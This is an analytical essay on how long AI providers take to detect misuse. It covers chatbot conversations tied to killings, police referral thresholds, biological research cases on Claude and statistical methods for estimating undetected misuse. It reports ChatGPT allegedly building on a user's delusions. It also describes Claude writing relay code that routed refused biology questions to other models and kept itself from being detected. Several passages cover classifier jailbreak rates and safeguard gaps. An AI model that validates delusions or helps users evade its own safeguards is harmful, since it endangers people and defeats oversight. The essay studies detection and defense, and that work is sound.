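Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Futurism, he had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting and had also asked practical questions about a gun and ammunition. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over the case.

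Gun owners often ask practical questions about guns, and a student could ask about public reactions to shootings for an essay. The questions are more worrying together, but if Ikner asked the most revealing ones on the day of the attack, even a correct alert could have come too late.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. Her estate's executor, First County Bank, alleges that ChatGPT accepted and built on Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that there had been attempts to kill him. Courthouse News reported that the lawsuit relies on conversations posted to social media. Soelberg presumably posted them before the killing, so outsiders could have seen some of the same warning signs as OpenAI.

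A referral threshold based on violent plans could easily miss a case like this, because the quoted chats show fear of other people but no stated intention to hurt them. A mental health worker might have recognised the danger, but reviewers looking for a target, a method and a date would have found little to report.

| Attack | First relevant use | OpenAI's discovery | What someone could have recognised beforehand |
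|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Unclear | No sign of any before the attack | Questions about a gun and about reactions to a shooting |
| Connecticut, August 2025 | Unclear | No sign of any before the attack | Delusions about being in danger, but no threat in the quoted chats |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | May 2025, or December 2024 if fiction counts (alleged) | June 2025, and after the attack for the second account | Named targets and a stated intention (alleged) |

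We know about these chats because the users went on to kill people or are accused of it. The cases don't show how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and a provider would need that number to set a sensible threshold.

### Should providers refer more users to the police?

Referring more users to the police could save lives, because officers can visit someone, speak to the family and remove weapons, none of which a provider can do. A missed attack also does far more harm than most mistaken referrals.

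This suggests that the chance of an attack needn't be high to justify a referral. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will attack, *B* the harm an attack would do, *q* the chance that a referral prevents it, and *c* the harm that a referral does to someone who was never going to attack. A referral does more good than harm on average if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c* / (*qB*).

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral prevents one attack in five (both numbers are invented), a provider should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking. At that threshold, it would refer about 2,000 harmless people for each real attacker, and about 10,000 for each attack prevented.

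The police couldn't investigate each referral as carefully if they received too many. If the extra work reduced the chance of preventing an attack from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, the threshold for referral would rise to about 1 in 200. Providers that refer too many people can therefore make every referral less useful, including the most important ones.

A needless police visit can also do serious harm. Armed officers may confront someone in a mental health crisis, or question a novelist about a fictional murder. Police in some countries would use a provider's reports against political opponents. O'Leary stresses in the letter that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of hundreds of millions of users while it looks for the few who are dangerous. A provider can restore an account it banned by mistake, but a referral gives private conversations to the state, and the user may not be able to undo the consequences.

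The formula leaves out people who are never referred but stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear the police. Some have violent thoughts that frighten them and might accept a suggestion to see a doctor. If they stop talking, the chatbot can't make that suggestion, and the provider loses its chance to notice the few who are dangerous. The number of people who would react this way is unknown, and it could easily change whether a lower threshold does more good than harm.

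Chats quoted in the Tumbler Ridge complaint show how a provider could treat such people differently. ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar that dark thoughts without intention to act were more common than people realised. That would reassure many users, and most of them may well have no intention to act. But she allegedly replied that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. Intentions, named places and access to weapons are better grounds for a referral than violent thoughts or fiction alone, although they wouldn't have identified Soelberg.

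How soon an attack might happen should affect how quickly a provider refers someone more than whether it does. An attack planned for tomorrow requires an emergency call, while a plan with no date leaves time for a second reviewer, an expert opinion or a request for local officers to check on the person. If the complaint quotes Van Rootselaar's messages accurately and the reviewers read them, the provider should have referred her even under a rule that excluded nearly everyone who writes about violence.

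## What does detection lag mean for biological misuse?

When someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the provider has only seconds to block a dangerous answer, but it may have months or years to discover the project before anyone can use the weapon. A provider that detects the misuse a week later is too late to withhold the answer, but it may still be able to help stop the laboratory work that follows.

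### Why the loss could be so large

An outbreak of a contagious disease could keep growing after the police had arrested everyone responsible, whereas the attack at Tumbler Ridge ended when the attacker died. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, quotes the company's estimate that a 1% chance each year of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Anthropic thinks a new biological weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, although it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible.

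Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases it at 5–20%. Multiplying these gives a chance per decade of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group, or 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 for ten such groups. The ten-group range matches the range of overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports. At its high end, or 0.2% a year, an event ten times as bad as COVID-19 would have about twice the expected yearly damage of the 1% example. Mowshowitz thinks several of Anthropic's estimates are too low, especially the one for accidental release. All of these estimates are educated guesses, but even the low ones imply a large expected loss.

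Banning a user achieves less against biological misuse than against fraud, because someone who has already received a useful answer can save it, follow it in a laboratory and pass it on, and the provider can't take it back.

How much detection lag matters depends on whether the user needs one answer or many. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic considers sustained use more dangerous than single exchanges. A ban would cut off a team that needs help with a new problem every week, at least until it found another account or model. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use probably adds more risk, but points out that a group might have only one obstacle left, which a single answer could remove. A ban would then come too late, even if the provider discovered the misuse within an hour.

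### Why a weapon can still take months or years

After getting an answer, the user still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and test the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how long this takes a beginner. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Only nine completed the three core tasks.

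The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Most beginners who had to set up their own laboratory would therefore need much more than eight weeks, if they succeeded at all.

Past weapons programmes lasted much longer. The Soviet Union ran its Biopreparat programme for nearly two decades from the early 1970s. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990 to 1995, and its biological attacks aren't known to have killed anyone. A crude attack can take less time. The Rajneeshee movement's 1984 contamination of salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants, one of the cases in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, took months to plan.

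None of these durations is a safe minimum. Biopreparat worked on many weapons, Aum Shinrikyo made mistakes that a better-trained group might avoid, and laboratory methods have improved since then. Lead time also starts at the first use of the model, which may come late in a project. An expert who already has a laboratory and samples could ask a model about the last unsolved problem, and the provider would have weeks instead of years to detect the misuse.

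### How much do the models help?

AI could shorten the lead time or let people succeed who would otherwise fail. Hong and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

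The AI group did better on some smaller measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They also generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

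The trial makes a very large benefit to beginners unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well behind the best models.

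Assessments of newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it has no safeguards at all. In its September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

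That second judgement depends partly on where Anthropic sets its threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model can therefore significantly help such groups and still fall below the threshold.

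The newer assessments are compatible with the trial because they concern stronger models and, in part, more capable users. But they are a developer's judgements, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the 2026 models. Hong and colleagues found that high scores on biology tests could overestimate how useful models were to beginners in a real laboratory.

In the trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions, or roughly 850 prompts each. A beginner who relied on a model this much would give the provider hundreds of chances to notice the misuse, while an expert with one question would give it very few.

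### Five cases on Claude

Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research in its September 2026 report and wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before. All five cases involved users in regions where Claude isn't available, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Blocked | Got through | Length of use | What led to discovery |
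|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito-borne virus | Requests for help with a grant application | Code for the relay, and later editing of research material | Unknown | A blocked request in May 2026 |
| Bird flu | High-risk work on stronger models | Planning, data analysis and editing on weaker models | Several weeks | Not stated |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | Nothing in the grant application | The full application | About an hour | Not stated |
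| Animal venoms | Little | A catalogue of toxins and software for modifying them | Unknown | Not stated |
| Redesigned toxins | Little | Computer design work and progress reports | Unknown, perhaps three months or more | Not stated |

In the first case, Anthropic found the relay for life scientists by investigating a blocked grant application. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the application, but staff looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The classifier blocked help with the application immediately, but the relay had already been running for an unknown time.

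The relay's developer returned within days of the ban and changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Before each new version went into use, a test checked that Claude wouldn't receive questions it would normally refuse. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer presented as a way to avoid excessive refusals. The change made the relay harder to discover again, because a blocked request had exposed it in May and Anthropic would now receive fewer such requests.

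All of the bird flu researcher's thousands of messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two models with weaker safeguards, because the classifiers on stronger models reliably block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. The plan was at a very early stage, but the research group probably already had samples of the virus, which would shorten the plan's lead time.

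In the third case, a relay with more than a dozen customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics, in about an hour. Even a daily search of stored conversations would probably have found the exchange only after the customer had the finished document. But a grant application usually comes months before the work it proposes, so discovery a week later could still have come well before the experiments.

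In the toxin case, the researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme. If the researcher wrote at least two reports when each was due, the use lasted at least about three months. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The stated aim of the venom project, for example, was to find new painkillers and antidepressants. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

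Misuse begins only when there is a harmful purpose, so there may be no detection lag in these cases. Anthropic could establish that the users had evaded its regional restrictions, and it gave this as its reason for banning the accounts in the venom and toxin cases. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a provider that could read every message they wrote might have found no sign of a weapon.

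### Blocking the answer before the user sees it

A classifier that runs during the exchange can withhold an answer even if no one at the provider has discovered the misuse. When the classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a biology request it should restrict, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions restricted this way. The company then rewrote the rules that define harmless content, retrained the classifier and cut the number of switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests.

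The update could also help with detection. If the 85% were all harmless questions, a switch is now almost seven times as likely to deserve a reviewer's attention. The classifier still deliberately restricts some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

Even a classifier that sometimes fails can give early warning. The first generation of Anthropic's classifier system let through 4.4% of jailbreak attempts. If each attempt had that chance independently, a persistent user would have about a 59% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. But the user would fail about 22 times on average before succeeding, so a provider that reviewed those failures promptly could ban the user before the first success. The provider would lose this advantage if the user spread the attempts over many accounts or practised on another company's model.

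Anthropic hasn't published a comparable success rate for its latest biological classifiers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* instead compares two ways of finding their weaknesses. From April to September 2026, the company paid outsiders who found ways past three generations of the classifiers on eight test questions. An automated attacker built by Anthropic then beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. The automated attacker needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest took weeks to months. The faster search should help Anthropic repair weaknesses sooner, but the results also show that the classifiers still have some. A well-equipped attacker might automate the search too.

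OpenAI has used a similar safeguard, a monitor that reasons about biological content. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that the monitor blocked 98.7% of the risky conversations its testers had collected. The test didn't cover users who reworded a request after a block, and both models are now old.

Blocking also works only where the provider has switched it on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off alert logging, so neither safeguard could reveal a problem for eleven months.

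Anthropic had kept the conversations and later used a model to search them. The search flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use. If they had found a serious case, it could have been almost a year old.

A second failure on the same platforms took much longer to detect than to contain. A few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers. The access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

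### Why dual-use research gets past the classifiers

A classifier can recognise a request's topic much more easily than its purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either could look like one from someone developing a weapon.

A provider can restrict the whole topic or let some dangerous work through. Anthropic has restricted it on Fable 5, where questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. This makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on its less capable models, which is why the venom and toxin projects got through.

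Switching to a weaker model doesn't necessarily stop the work. The customer who drafted the grant application in an hour used Opus 5, which is also the fallback model for Fable 5's restricted questions. The switch limits the quality of the help, but this protection shrinks if each new fallback model is more capable than the last.

### Would trusted access solve the problem?

Anthropic has concluded from these cases that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, which means checking who users are before relaxing the safeguards. Its Life Sciences Verification Program does this for Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. *Claude Mythos 5.2* is also available only to vetted organisations.

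Trusted access lets a provider check whether a person has a legitimate reason to do this work, which a classifier can't determine from a single message. Knowing the person's verified employer and described project also makes later alerts easier to interpret. For example, a question about a toxin would stand out if it came from a vaccine researcher whose work didn't involve it, but might mean nothing coming from an anonymous account. If most professional biologists join, the provider can restrict dual-use work for everyone else with less harm to science.

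However, a credible employer doesn't prove a harmless purpose. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and the toxin researcher worked for a national programme. Anthropic's regional rules would have excluded both, but a similar researcher in a supported country might pass. After approval, they would face fewer automatic blocks, so discovering misuse would depend more on stored records and human review. Trusted access could therefore lengthen the lag for the few people who deceive the vetting process, even though it keeps many others out.

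The vetting can also be weak. Outside vendors vetted the contractors on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even someone seeking to make a known weapon. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judged that such a person could probably have been hired before April 2026. A programme for scientists would presumably check more carefully, but someone could still steal a verified account, or its holder could share it with colleagues.

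Users can also go elsewhere, and the relay already sent restricted questions to more permissive models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI models may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted biological software from public literature and code. They could also help users restore abilities that developers removed. Vetting at one company would then delay a determined group only until it found or built a substitute.

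Vetting burdens some honest scientists. Someone at a large university can prove their employment more easily than someone at a small start-up, and a scientist in an unsupported region can't join at all. For the most dangerous capabilities, I think the case for vetting is still strong, since the alternatives are to block nearly everyone or to rely on a classifier that can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. Providers need to keep monitoring users after approving them to make up for the relaxed safeguards.

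### Can a late discovery still stop a weapon?

One view is that searching old conversations is of little use in biology, because the user already has the answer. The relay case supports this. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, the research on the mosquito-borne virus continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. Local police were unlikely to stop the work because it was part of a state-sponsored programme.

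Anthropic argues that early insight still offers a "window of opportunity" for policy and, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement. Scientists sometimes tell Claude things that they keep out of official documents, as the toxin researcher did. Even after the model has answered, a government that learned of a project this way could restrict exports of equipment, question the country responsible or start preparing a vaccine.

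Late discovery is most likely to help against a private group in a country whose police are willing to act. Officers could search a laboratory or ask suppliers to stop deliveries, and the group might need months to recover. In the simple model of prevented harm, where the provider's response ends the harm, a lead time of 90 days almost always leaves time for discovery. Here the authorities also need time to work out what the chats mean. If a project takes six months and the authorities need four to confirm the threat and intervene, the provider has to discover it within two.

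The evidence may be incomplete by the time a provider discovers the misuse. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days would have only the last month of a six-month project, and with zero data retention it would have nothing. The evidence may also be ambiguous, as in Anthropic's 30-day sweep, which turned up mostly ordinary civilian science. Reporting every such project to the police would expose many innocent scientists to suspicion, and in some countries to danger.

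Faster investigations would leave the authorities more time. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that can investigate misuse with little or no human involvement, but the system will start with cyberattacks. For biology, the company would still need people who can judge whether a project makes sense as medicine, and who may need to ask the project's scientists.

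## Can true detection lags be estimated from caught cases?

The earlier calculations of prevented harm assumed an average lag of 14 days, and no published data could replace that assumption with a measured one. Investigators often know only roughly when the misuse began. The agency behind the fake news network, for example, had access to Claude for between 81 days and about 15 months. Published cases also leave out undiscovered misuse and some of the misuse that providers discover. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

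Researchers who study epidemics, drug use and price-fixing have had the same problems for decades. Some of their methods would work for AI misuse, but only with data that providers don't yet publish.

### 832 accounts and almost no dates

Even a large set of caught cases can lack the dates needed to estimate detection lags. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done, and the researchers matched the summaries to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of malicious activity and a risk score for each account, but no start date, discovery date or length of use. The researchers must have had at least one date for each account, because they compared the first half of the year with the second.

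The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic investigated and banned. The researchers chose the ones with enough detail to identify techniques, and the median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. An account that Anthropic banned after one malicious request could hardly have shown that many, so the sample probably leaves out many of the accounts that Anthropic caught fastest.

Outsiders know how long the misuse lasted for almost none of these 832 accounts. Six of the 17 cases in the earlier table involve hacking or extortion, and only two have a stated length, nine months for the Vietnam campaign and one month for the French-speaking hacktivist. The hacktivist was active in spring 2026, perhaps after the study period ended. One hacker can use several accounts, so these numbers don't give the exact share of accounts with a known duration.

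The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. An average lag would be just as hard to interpret. If a provider begins to catch patient hackers it used to miss, the average lag of its caught cases goes up even though its detection has improved.

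### Why recent cases look short

A provider's list of caught cases can't include a lag longer than the time since the misuse began. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from right censoring, in which researchers know that a case exists and are still waiting for it to end. A provider has no list of the misusers it hasn't discovered, so its data are truncated.

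Suppose that new schemes start at an even rate over 12 months, and that lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. A scheme that started in January has had nearly a year to come to light. One that started in December has had at most a month, so it can be on the list only if its lag was very short. With a mean lag of *m* and a period of *T*, the share of schemes caught by the end is

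1 − (*m*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)),

which is about 57% here. A lag of *t* months can appear on the list only if the scheme began in the first 12 − *t* months, so the number of caught cases with that lag is proportional to (12 − *t*) × e^(−*t*/6). Their average lag is 2.9 months, less than half the true mean.

| True mean lag | Schemes caught by the end of the year | Average lag of the caught cases |
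|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 0.9 months |
| 3 months | 75% | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 57% | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 37% | 3.4 months |
| 24 months | 21% | 3.7 months |

When true lags are long, the average lag among caught cases is a very poor guide to them. It rises by less than a month as the true average goes from six months to two years, and for lag distributions of this shape it cannot exceed four months.

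The simplest remedy is to wait and recalculate. Two years later, the provider would have caught about 99% of the schemes that began in the original 12 months, and the average lag among those caught would be close to six months. But this assumes that the provider eventually catches everyone, and after two years it has probably replaced the detection system it was measuring.

The same error affected early estimates of COVID-19's incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. Charniga and colleagues cite an analysis of data from early 2020 in which correcting for truncation raised the mean from 3.49 days to 4.69. The correction also raised the estimated quarantine length needed to cover 99% of cases from ten days to 14.

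Growth in misuse also makes lags look short, because most of the schemes that could be caught on a given day are new. Suppose the true average lag is six months. If the number of new schemes doubled every six months, the cases caught in any week would have an average lag of about 3.5 months, however far back the provider's records went. If the number had been halving every six months for years, the average would be nearly 20 months. A provider that drove misusers away could therefore appear to be getting slower at detecting misuse.

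Better detection can also mislead, by temporarily raising the average lag among caught cases. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, modelled groups of companies that secretly fix prices. When the authorities become more likely to discover cartels, the weakest ones break up at once. The cartels discovered next are longer-lasting ones, so the average duration of discovered cartels rises for a while. Similarly, a provider that introduces a good new classifier may catch many old schemes and report its longest lags just as its detection becomes faster.

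### Why published cases may look long

A long campaign gives a provider more chances to notice it and more evidence to find, while someone who misuses a model for an afternoon and stops may never be caught. Suppose a provider has a 10% chance each week of catching any active scheme, and that, if not caught, half of all schemes would end after one week and the other half after 20. The provider catches 10% of the short schemes and 88% of the long ones, so about nine in ten of the schemes it catches are long. Caught schemes last 6.6 weeks on average, compared with 4.9 weeks for all schemes.

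Economists had disagreed about whether discovered cartels last longer than undiscovered ones or not as long. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...?*, showed that there may be no difference. If all cartels are equally likely to collapse and equally likely to be discovered, the discovered ones are a representative sample. If some cartels are much less stable, they tend to collapse before anyone finds them, so the discovered ones last longer than the average cartel. If some are much easier to discover, they are over-represented in the sample, so its average duration is too short.

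In most of the combinations that Harrington and Wei tried, the error was under 20%, although it reached about 34% in one. The errors could be much larger for AI misuse. Harrington and Wei assumed average chances of discovery between 5% and 15% per period, whereas a provider may block one user within seconds and take months to find another.

Their analysis also implies, more discouragingly, that the durations of discovered cartels show how fast cartels end, but not how many end because of discovery. Earlier studies had put the rate at which cartels end at around 15% a year, and many economists took this to be the chance of getting caught. But the durations could be the same whether authorities discover almost every cartel or almost none. Likewise, if the hackers a provider catches have used its model for two months on average, the provider may be catching nearly all hackers at about that point,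 or most hackers may finish their work and leave unnoticed.

Choosing which cases to publish can distort the average further. In the example with a true mean of six months, suppose the chance of publication is proportional to the lag, because long campaigns make better case studies. The caught cases would then average 2.9 months and the published ones 4.8 months. The published average is closer to the true mean only because two errors partly cancel, and with slightly different assumptions it could be too high.

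### What statistical corrections can do

Uncertain dates are the easiest of these problems to correct. Interval-censored survival analysis uses the earliest and latest possible dates for each onset and discovery to find the distribution of lags that best fits all the ranges. For the drone freelancers, onset was in mid-May 2026 and discovery could have been any day from then to the end of August. Charniga and colleagues advise against using the midpoint of each range, because this can bias the result.

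The recommended method starts by assuming that misuse is equally likely to have begun on any date within a range. This introduces little error if the range is a few days, but if it is a year and misuse is growing, the onset is more likely to fall near the end. For most published cases, the only limit on how early the misuse could have begun is the model's release date, so these cases would contribute very little to the estimate.

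Interval censoring is also a better way to record cases where the provider has deleted older evidence. If a provider keeps conversations for 30 days and finds misuse in the oldest of them, it should record a lag of "at least 30 days" rather than exactly 30 days.

Truncation requires a different correction. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, studied people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Researchers knew about the patients who had already developed AIDS, but not how many others were infected but still well, so Lagakos and colleagues analysed the process in reverse time.

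A provider could estimate what share of lags under two months are also under one month by using only schemes that began at least two months before the data end. It has already caught every such scheme with a lag under two months, so truncation can't distort the estimate. It would then estimate the share of lags under three months that are also under two, and so on up to 12 months, and multiply the shares together.

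In the example, this would correct the average from 2.9 months to 4.1, the true mean for lags of up to a year. The method can't show that about 14% of schemes have longer lags, because a year of data contains no such cases. Lagakos and colleagues therefore claim to estimate only the "identifiable aspects" of the distribution.

To get from 4.1 months to the true mean of six, a statistician has to assume a shape for the missing part of the distribution, and the result is very sensitive to chance. With 50 caught cases, chance alone could easily put the observed average anywhere between 2.2 and 3.5 months. If lags are exponentially distributed, those averages correspond to true means of about three and 15 months. The corrections also assume that lags stay the same throughout the period, which is doubtful for a company that keeps adding classifiers.

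None of these methods accounts for cases that could never be caught. At best, a statistician can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under several assumptions about those cases. Suppose the corrected lags average six months among schemes the provider eventually catches. If the provider catches every scheme, it catches half of them within 4.2 months. If 30% of schemes are never caught, catching half of the total takes 7.5 months. If 50% are never caught, the provider never reaches half.

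### Estimating how many cases nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the size of a wild animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, with overlapping lists of people. Suppose a provider finds 40 schemes through its own work and 10 through outside tips, with 4 schemes on both lists. Its own work found 4 of the 10 schemes that outsiders noticed, or 40%. If those 10 are a fair sample, its own work also found 40% of all schemes, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two lists contain 46 different schemes, which leaves an estimated 54 that nobody has found.

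With such a small overlap, one scheme makes a large difference. An overlap of three would give a total of 133, and an overlap of five would give 80. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a variant called Chapman's formula,

(*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is now the number of cases on both. For the 40, ten and four schemes, it gives a total of about 89.

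A reliable count of all schemes, including undetected ones, could put a minimum on the median lag even if nobody knew exactly when the undetected schemes began. If all 100 schemes began more than a year ago and only 46 have been detected, the median lag is more than a year, whatever the average for the 46, because the other 54 have already gone undetected for that long.

However, the calculation works only if being on one list doesn't change a scheme's chance of being on the other. This is unlikely for AI misuse, because a tip often starts an internal investigation, as it did with the radio station in the Central African Republic, and a provider might then put the case on both lists. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) compare this to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second sample. If two of the four shared schemes reached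 the provider's own list only because of a tip, that list should have 38 schemes and the overlap should be two. The estimate then rises to 38 × 10 ÷ 2 = 190.

Early bans have the opposite effect. If a provider stops a propaganda operation before it publishes anything, outsiders have nothing to report. Suppose that four of the schemes the provider stopped would otherwise have led to tips. There would then have been 14 tips and an overlap of eight, and the estimate would have been 40 × 14 ÷ 8 = 70.

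A sensitivity analysis can cover both possibilities. In the original example, only the provider found 36 of the schemes, only outsiders found six, and both found four. If *r* is the odds ratio between the two lists, the number of schemes that nobody found is *r* × 36 × 6 ÷ 4. An *r* of 1 means the lists are independent. An *r* above 1 means the provider is more likely to find schemes that outsiders also find, perhaps because some schemes are conspicuous to everyone.

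| Odds ratio between the lists | Schemes nobody found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 73 |
| 1 | 54 | 100 |
| 2 | 108 | 154 |
| 5 | 270 | 316 |

The 46 known schemes fit every row equally well. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that, without further assumptions, the number of missed schemes could be anything from zero upwards. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) notes that lists in human rights work usually overlap too much, which makes the estimated totals too low. Estimates of AI misuse might also be too low, since tips often start investigations, but early bans make the direction of the error hard to predict.

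A third list would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because two lists alone can't show whether they are independent. But three may not be enough. Jones and colleagues analysed treatment, arrest and probation records of 192,551 people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine. Four statistical models fitted the records perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure infeasible, and the records provided no basis for choosing among the other three.

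Published reports on AI misuse don't allow even the calculation with two lists. In the 15 cases with a stated source, the company credits either its own work or an outsider, so the number of cases that both found is unknown. Even with better records of sources, the estimate would leave out any scheme that neither could find, such as one with no stored conversations and no victim who suspects anything. Adding 100 such schemes to the example would leave its estimate at 100.

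### Random audits and planted accounts

A provider could avoid the problem of dependent lists by checking accounts at random. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) describes this approach, called the anchor stream design, for disease testing in a closed community. People who think they are at risk come forward for tests, and researchers then test a small random sample of the whole community. They draw the sample only after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so the sampling can't affect who comes forward.

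A provider could let its usual systems run for a month and then have reviewers examine a random sample of accounts in depth. If the reviewers found ten misusers and the usual systems had already caught four of them, the provider would estimate that those systems catch 40% of misusers. That estimate would still be imprecise, but dependence between the two lists of misusers wouldn't bias it. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) includes a version for cases like this, where the random sample records both positive and negative results and the other list records only positives.

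The main drawback of an audit is that reviewers would have to examine many innocent people's accounts. If one account in 10,000 were used for serious misuse, they would have to examine about 100,000 accounts to find ten misusers. The provider could examine fewer by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but it would still have to include some that looked ordinary. An audit also misses any misuse that the reviewers fail to recognise.

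With planted test accounts, the provider knows exactly when the misuse began. Testers open accounts on the live service without telling the staff who review alerts, start imitating a known kind of misuse on a recorded day, and wait for the provider to notice. The imitation can be harmless, such as phishing emails sent only to the testers' own addresses. The testers also know which accounts the provider has missed, so those accounts stay in the data as censored observations instead of being lost to truncation. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, can then include them.

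Suppose testers plant 40 accounts that imitate one kind of misuse and run them for 90 days, and the provider discovers 26. The provider has caught 65% within 90 days, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 78%, and the median lag is about the time it took to discover the 20th account. These 40 accounts would give a better estimate for that kind of misuse than all the published cases together.

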